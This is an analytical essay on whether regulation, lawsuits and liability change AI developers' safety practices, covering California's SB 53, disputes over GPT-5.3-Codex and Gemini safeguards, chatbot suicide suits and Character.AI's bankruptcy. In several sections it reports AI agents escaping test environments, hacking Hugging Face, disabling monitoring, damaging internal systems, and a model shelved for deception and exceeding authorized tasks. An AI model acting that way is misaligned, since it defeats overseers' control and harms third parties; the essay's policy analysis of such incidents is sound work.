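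According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines backed by penalties approached. The frameworks still had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter AI laws, so it is not a neutral grader, but it was already critical before the law took effect. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, gave the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ each, those of Meta and xAI a D+, and those of DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud an F.

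German companies similarly disclosed far more in their privacy policies after the GDPR, without writing them more clearly. But nobody can separate the effect of California's law on AI developers from that of the EU's code of practice, which calls for similar documents. Developers were also releasing more capable models, and would have had to revise their frameworks at some point anyway.

Anthropic's compliance with SB 53 is the best available example of a company promising less once the promise became enforceable. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. The state could enforce this vague framework but not the more detailed policy. Anthropic's lawyers may have worried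 more about lawsuits than the small fine, and they may also have wanted a stable document that would not need legal review each time the research staff revised a test.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a developer had broken SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The accompanying safety report, *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), describes this as the company's first launch of a model treated as "High" risk in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but chose to act as if it did.

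OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for a model in that category, to stop it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require those safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

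The Midas Project replied that OpenAI had admitted it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests, while an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

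Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI took other precautions, withholding full access through its programming interface, which would have let customers automate the model at scale, and restricting high-risk cybersecurity uses to vetted professionals. The dispute is therefore about whether OpenAI took the particular precautions it had promised, which a company can fail to do while still managing the risk.

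The critics have the better case on the wording. OpenAI wrote the rule itself and explained that it had an unwritten condition only after applying it to a model for the first time, so accepting its reading takes a lot of trust. But a court might well accept the ambiguity as a defence, particularly since OpenAI disclosed its reading in the safety report.

No court has ruled on the matter. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation had warned in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves detection to journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A small nonprofit found the discrepancy by comparing two documents that OpenAI had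 published, a method that works only on breaches that a company's own documents reveal.

Google's framework promises new evaluations after a material increase in performance. On 12 February, Google updated its Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Asked for new evaluations, a spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, whose evaluations still applied, and that Google had done further safety tests. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led Gallagher to suspect that the updated Deep Think had been running on a new model. Google may have tested the update thoroughly, but nobody outside the company can check.

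### An incident outside the law's reach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This seemed like the kind of event SB 53's reporting duty was meant to cover. But a state official told a legislative hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days.

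The disclosures are a point in favour of voluntary conduct, but the companies also had other reasons to disclose. Hugging Face had been attacked and could have gone public itself. Once OpenAI had disclosed its incident, the other two companies risked looking worse if their own incidents leaked later.

In August OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53, a bill it had lobbied against in 2025. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen security throughout. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* called this the first request of its kind from a major developer. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the change could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals that cannot afford the same controls, but that the controls might still be needed (Quiroz-Gutierrez,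 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Scott Wiener thinks Governor Newsom should have signed the broader SB 1047 instead of vetoing it (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

The European Union may provide the first test of a large direct fine. On 4 December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, because both had disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Euronews had reported in October that the Commission was asking both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover such testing because it exempts research. If they are right, the largest fines available anywhere would not apply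 to the most serious publicly known failure of containment so far. Investigations based on the companies' own disclosures could also discourage other developers from reporting similar incidents.

### Safety features after suits over users' deaths

Lawsuits have produced the most visible changes, but in consumer chatbots rather than in how developers handle catastrophic risk. The families of several young people who died by suicide have sued OpenAI and Character.AI, a service for talking with invented characters.

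| Date | Lawsuit | What the company did | Other pressure at the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character.AI and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son | Character.AI announces stricter content limits for minors and a reminder after an hour of use | National press coverage |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI over harm to their children | Within days, it announces a separate model for teenagers and plans for parental controls | Texas's attorney general opens an investigation |
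| 26 August 2025 | Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI | The same day, OpenAI says it will introduce parental controls. It launches them on 29 September | Federal inquiry, Senate hearing, talks with California's attorney general |
| September 2025 | More families sue Character.AI | On 29 October, it announces that it will end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November | California passes a law on companion chatbots, and senators propose banning them for minors |
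| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google agree to settle with several families | OpenAI begins using software to estimate which ChatGPT users are under 18, as announced in September | California's chatbot law takes effect |

OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT 34 days after the Raine family sued and nearly three years after the product's launch, which suggests that the lawsuit may have prompted the change. The 1980s survey of chief executives similarly found that far more companies improved their products after they faced liability than in anticipation of it.

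But the last column gives another possible explanation for every row. Character.AI made the most drastic change in the table when it ended open-ended chats for minors, a year after the first suit, and it cited news reports and questions from regulators. OpenAI had begun some related work before the Raine suit, including break reminders, which it announced on 4 August 2025.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had unusual influence over OpenAI that autumn. In Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025), Bonta said the company had put some of its top people in a room with his office and was moving urgently to make changes. OpenAI needed his approval at the time to restructure, which it did in October, so it had reasons to please him that were unrelated to damages. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over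 the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarizing a Politico report, says the restructuring deal included a binding agreement on security, under which an internal committee reviews each model.

The suits most likely hastened changes that the companies were already considering, with publicity and regulators contributing as much as the prospect of paying. The changes may not protect teenagers, since features can go unused and children can lie about their age.

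Each family in these cases could also name the product and read the conversations, advantages that plaintiffs suing over a catastrophe would lack. That removes much of the difficulty of tracing the harm to a particular product, but the parties can still dispute what caused the death.

### When the defendant runs out of money

Character.AI, which investors had once valued at more than $1 billion, announced bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, Futurism reported. In early December it said a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval. The lawsuits may have contributed to the bankruptcy, but the company had also shut out its younger users and faced much richer competitors.

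Damages have little influence on a company in this condition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that families and other ordinary creditors have valid claims of $320 million and that the whole $32 million reaches them. Each would receive ten cents on the dollar. They would probably receive less, because secured lenders and the lawyers running the bankruptcy are paid first. Another $100 million in claims would only shrink everyone's share.

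Much of Character.AI's value had also left the company before the first family sued. In August 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license its technology and hire its founders, and investors received much of that money. Mostly other managers dealt with the later lawsuits. But Google was also a defendant and joined the January settlement, whose terms are confidential. A solvent co-defendant was probably worth more to the families than any award against Character.AI.

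A buyer in this kind of sale normally takes the business without its existing liabilities, so it is responsible only for harm that happens after it takes over. That responsibility can still shape the deal. Character.AI says the accounts and data of under-18s will not pass to the buyer, which removes the users most likely to lead to another suit. There was also pressure from public authorities, with 42 attorneys general objecting to a sale of users' chats.

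Bankruptcy automatically halts private suits for money, but a state can generally keep enforcing its safety and consumer laws, and a court order to stop a practice still binds a company that has no money. A duty that the state enforces directly therefore keeps some of its force after liability has lost nearly all of it, provided the authority seeks a court order and not just a fine.

### Safety promises as evidence of deception

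OpenAI has the money to pay if it loses in court. At least eight American states had sued it over ChatGPT's effects on users before California sued in November, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, and also sued its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. PPC Land (2026) reported that the ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida is seeking damages, a court order, the surrender of profits, and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

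The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) describes how OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe and trustworthy, including its statement that safety is "core to our mission," and then argues that the product was neither. Its first numbered paragraph reads "Not so," with a footnote to OpenAI's page on parental controls. OpenAI launched those controls a month after one family sued, and Florida now uses them as evidence against the company. If Florida wins on that theory, other companies could respond either by making such features work as advertised or by advertising them less.

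California's suit, filed on 16 November, concerns how OpenAI develops models, so it is closer to frontier safety commitments. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models in secure environments under constant monitoring, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued despite warning signs. It presents the Hugging Face incident as foreseeable, partly because OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for almost a decade. Van der Merwe and colleagues had predicted that developers' own warnings would help plaintiffs in this way.

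OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the incident OpenAI has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the claims.

The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists the remedies sought: orders to stop the practices and end the nuisance, restitution, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 per violation by each of the two defendants.

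The total penalty depends on how a judge counts violations. OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If each were one violation, the penalties would total about $400,000, less than SB 53's maximum for a single breach. But in a 2022 case over Johnson & Johnson's pelvic mesh implants, a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties by counting misleading communications separately. Counted that way, widely read assurances about safety could cost OpenAI far more than any penalty under SB 53. Having to surrender profits could cost it even more, and an order to change how it tests models might matter most.

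The suit may also give developers reasons both to disclose more and to disclose less. OpenAI had made public only 27 of those 80-odd incidents, and California cites the undisclosed ones against it, which should encourage fuller disclosure. But the complaint also relies on OpenAI's own published findings that its internal agents could disable monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. A company that had never studied those questions would have given the state less to quote. Which effect is stronger will depend on whether the court treats concealment as worse than the underlying failure.

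Developers can also respond to a legal duty by challenging it in court. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It has no penalty of its own, but the Institute for Law & AI expects the state to enforce it indirectly, through the Unfair Competition Law. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued to overturn the law, arguing that it violates free speech and takes trade secrets. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports experts' fears that an appeals court ruling could undermine disclosure laws across the country. The lawsuit suggests that even an indirectly enforced duty matters to the company, though it may have been mainly worried about the laws that might follow.

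### Restraint without a clear legal sanction

During 2026 OpenAI also paused some work when no law clearly required it to. In August, it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. It also halted some internal work on a model called Astra until it had stronger security controls. OpenAI said the new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research."

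Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a later model planned for October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. According to the Journal, the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

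The best evidence for self-regulation in the record is that a company gave up a planned release of a flagship product because the product failed the company's own test. The Seoul commitments call for this kind of decision.

Developers can face legal pressure even without a clear sanction. California Attorney General Bonta had announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident earlier in September, and he served a subpoena on OpenAI two days after the report about GPT-6.1 Astra, according to the dates in his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Releasing a model that had just failed an alignment test would have given the state strong evidence. OpenAI also had commercial reasons not to release it, because businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI's agents had already damaged its own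 research systems. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider was more cynical about the August pause, noting that it let OpenAI advertise how powerful its unreleased models were and then take credit for slowing them down.

The restraint was temporary, as OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A delay of a month or two may have been enough for safety if the company fixed the fault, but it is a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended pause that Anthropic had once promised.

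A Google DeepMind employee who took the breakouts seriously still doubted that such restraint would spread. The employee thought only the leading companies were in a position to ease off, and asked, "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?" Karnofsky and Kaplan had made a similar point about Anthropic, which was itself among the leaders.

That autumn both companies also let outsiders look more closely at their work. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

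No US statute in force required the companies to give evaluators this access. But both had signed the White House accord in September, which calls for outside audits, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. They may have been complying early with rules they expected, or reassuring investors. The access is still more useful than another published policy, because an evaluator inside the company can notice a breach that no public document reveals. But the companies chose the evaluators and can presumably end the arrangements, so the strongest evidence of whether the access matters will be how they respond when an evaluator finds something that would delay a major release.

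### What a convincing study would need

In every case so far, the developer faced several pressures at once, so the dates alone cannot show which one caused it to change. Between July and November 2026, for example, OpenAI changed a great deal while dealing with an embarrassing incident, a state investigation, a wave of lawsuits, a White House accord and the European Commission's new power to fine it.

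A better study would begin with comparable records from every developer, including those that made no commitments. For each model, the records would list the tests run, the results, the safeguards in place on the release date, and all serious incidents. They would serve the same purpose as the emissions reports used to test Responsible Care. Public reports are inadequate for this, as the gap between 27 and more than 80 incidents shows.

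Ziosi and a dozen colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) that SB 53 is meant to produce this kind of evidence, and that California still needs better evaluators and fuller incident reports to achieve this. The confidential summaries that large developers send to the state could become the most useful data if officials let researchers analyse them.

The study would also need a comparison group, which is hard to find. Developers release one model nationwide, so comparing states would fail for the same reason it misled researchers studying data breach laws. It would be more promising to compare companies just above and just below SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, or one company's conduct in Europe and in the United States. Researchers could also compare how well a company keeps its voluntary and its enforceable promises. If Anthropic's staff follow the detailed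 voluntary policy as faithfully as the enforceable one, the penalty adds little.

The small number of developers limits all of these comparisons. Suppose ten developers are alike except that a new law covers five of them, and five of the ten improve their testing. If all five improvements are at covered companies, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 252. If only four are, the result is much weaker evidence, because chance would put at least four at covered companies about one time in ten. A single company that improved for an unrelated reason could therefore decide the result. Counting models or individual promises would give larger numbers but not much more information, because decisions within one company tend to be correlated.

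Random audits would get around much of this. California's workplace safety agency chose some sites for inspection by lottery, which made it possible to show that inspections prevent injuries. A state could likewise pick a few promises at random from each developer's framework every quarter, send an auditor to check them, and then compare how well developers keep the audited and unaudited kinds of promise in later quarters. Staff might take more care over everything once they knew an auditor could come, in which case the comparison would understate the effect of audits. Even so, the first round alone would show how often developers keep their promises when no one has accused them of breaking one, which nobody outside the companies now knows.
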